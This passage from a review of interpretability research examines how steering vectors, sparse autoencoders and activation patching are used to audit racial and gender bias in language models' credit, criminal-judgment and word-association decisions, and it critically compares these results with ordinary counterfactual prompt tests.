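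Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for individual features that represented race. The features that differed most between the groups did not correspond to racial categories. They suggest that racial information may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. A third possibility is that the difference vector partly reflects properties of the names other than race.

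The study shows that names produce a consistent internal difference and that greatly enlarging this difference can change Gemma's decisions. It does not show that the model uses race under the standard mortgage prompt, or that parity depends on suppressing it.

### Steering over a more realistic range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, limit the size of their interventions. They first compute a vector v for a concept such as gender from texts in which the concept is more or less strongly present. They weight each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with one side or the other, and then replace each hidden state h with

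h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·v̂]v̂ + λv,

where h₀ is the average hidden state for neutral texts and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The second term removes the gender signal already present, and λv adds a controlled amount. They scale v so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover the range of signals in a separate set of texts. The bias score is the slope of the model's output against λ. As they acknowledge, that range may not match the prompts in a real audit. Sentences written to express gender stereotypes, for example, may carry a much stronger signal than a loan application does.

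The evaluation covered four simulated tasks: criminal judgments, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. Most models showed little bias on the admissions and medical tasks, whether tested with steering or with ordinary counterfactual prompts.

In credit scoring, both methods suggest that Llama-3.1-8B favours women, but they disagree about how much. Stating that an applicant was female instead of male lowered the model's predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.69 percentage points, while the steering score was −5.11. These numbers aren't on exactly the same scale, because the steering score measures the change per unit of λ and the full range of λ covers two units.

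Cyberey and colleagues then tested whether the larger steering score predicted a gap that stating the gender had not revealed. They replaced the stated gender with first names whose proportions of female and male bearers were known. With only the most strongly gendered names, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions widened to −4.26 points, close to the steering score. In Fin-Llama3-8B, a finance model, stating the gender had suggested a bias in the opposite direction from steering (1.10 against −3.66), but using names gave −1.84, the same direction as steering.

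This is better evidence about ordinary use than flipping decisions with an enlarged vector, because the gap also appeared with unmodified hidden states. However, Llama's gap was only −1.26 with a slightly broader set of strongly gendered names. The change from −1.26 to −4.26 seems large for such a small increase in the gender signal, so the most strongly gendered names may also differ in other ways, such as frequency or ethnicity. In Qwen2.5-7B, stating the gender had a larger effect than the names, so explicit wording did not always underestimate the bias.

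They also checked whether steering changed how the models used other information. For each variable in the credit applications, they estimated its share of the variation in the predictions (its first-order Sobol' index). Steering changed this share by at most 0.01 for the five most important variables, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. Steering apparently barely changed the influence of credit history, savings and employment, which would be unlikely if it had merely disrupted the model. The main text does not compare the gender vector with random vectors of equal length, so we can't tell how unusual its effect is.

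### When steering and stated race disagree

The criminal judgment task gives more reason for caution. The prompts contained one statement by a defendant, written in either African American Language or White Mainstream English, and no other evidence. In a second version, they stated the defendant's race directly. Cyberey and colleagues also computed two race vectors, one from texts in the two dialects and one from texts written to express a racial identity. The scores below are for conviction, and a positive score means more convictions for Black defendants:

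| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

The dialect test supports the view that output audits miss a dependence that steering reveals, but the test that states the speaker's race does not. In the dialect test, Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American Language only 2.91 percentage points more often, but had a steering score of 19.66. Stating the race produced large output effects in all four models, in the opposite direction from steering.

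Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between the two prompt tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable, and note that both steering vectors always show conviction bias in the same direction. That consistency shows the steering result is fairly robust to the choice of texts, though Saul-7B's score fell from 19.66 to 4.62 with the identity vector, which came from a different layer. The consistency doesn't show that steering predicts what the model will do when a prompt describes a defendant as Black. The models may treat an explicit statement of race differently from the associations the vectors capture, in which case a single score for "sensitivity to race" cannot describe both.

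### Representing race more strongly can reduce bias

*Aligned but Blind* gives evidence for such a distinction. The researchers asked Llama 3 models to match "black" and "white" with positive and negative words, without saying whether the two words meant colours or races, and also asked the models directly whether they agreed with racial associations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model to be safe and helpful reduced its agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the matching task, however, the share of responses that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would indicate no preference.

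The researchers used activation patching on the 8-billion-parameter models to find out how they interpreted "black" and "white". One prompt asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The researchers replaced the masked word's hidden state with the state for "black" or "white" from the matching task, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. With states from the trained model, the probability of "colour" rose by 0.188 more than that of "race". With states from the base model, the difference was close to zero (−0.022). When the matching task used names associated with race instead, the difference for the trained model favoured "race" (−0.345), so the model could still represent race when the context made it obvious.

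To test whether this affected bias, they saved hidden states for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the 8-billion-parameter model did the matching task. Biased responses fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Inserting the states in early layers reduced bias most, and inserting them after layer 18 had little or no effect. The main text does not report a control using states from a phrase about colours, which would be useful because replacing the original states might itself weaken any learned association.

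Further training produced a larger reduction, cutting biased responses by 54.9 percentage points, from 97.3% to 42.4%. The 431 training examples paired ambiguous questions about "black" and "white" with answers about race. The paper's introduction attributes the 54.9-point reduction to inserting race-related activations, but the results section shows that it came from the training. The training also taught the model to mention race in its answers, so the reduction can't be attributed to the internal representation alone.

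Agreement with explicit racial associations also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when the training changed only the early layers, and to 0.5% when it changed all layers. But after changing all layers, 16.8% of responses gave no clear answer, compared with 3.7% after changing only the early layers and 0.7% before the training.

These results count against treating a weaker representation of race as a sign of fairness. In the matching task, an audit that scored models higher for treating "black" and "white" as colours rather than races would have ranked the trained 8-billion-parameter model above its base version, even though inserting racial information reduced the trained model's bias. The experiments did not measure the distance between counterfactual prompts, so they do not show that a larger distance between Emily's and Lakisha's applications would make mortgage decisions fairer.
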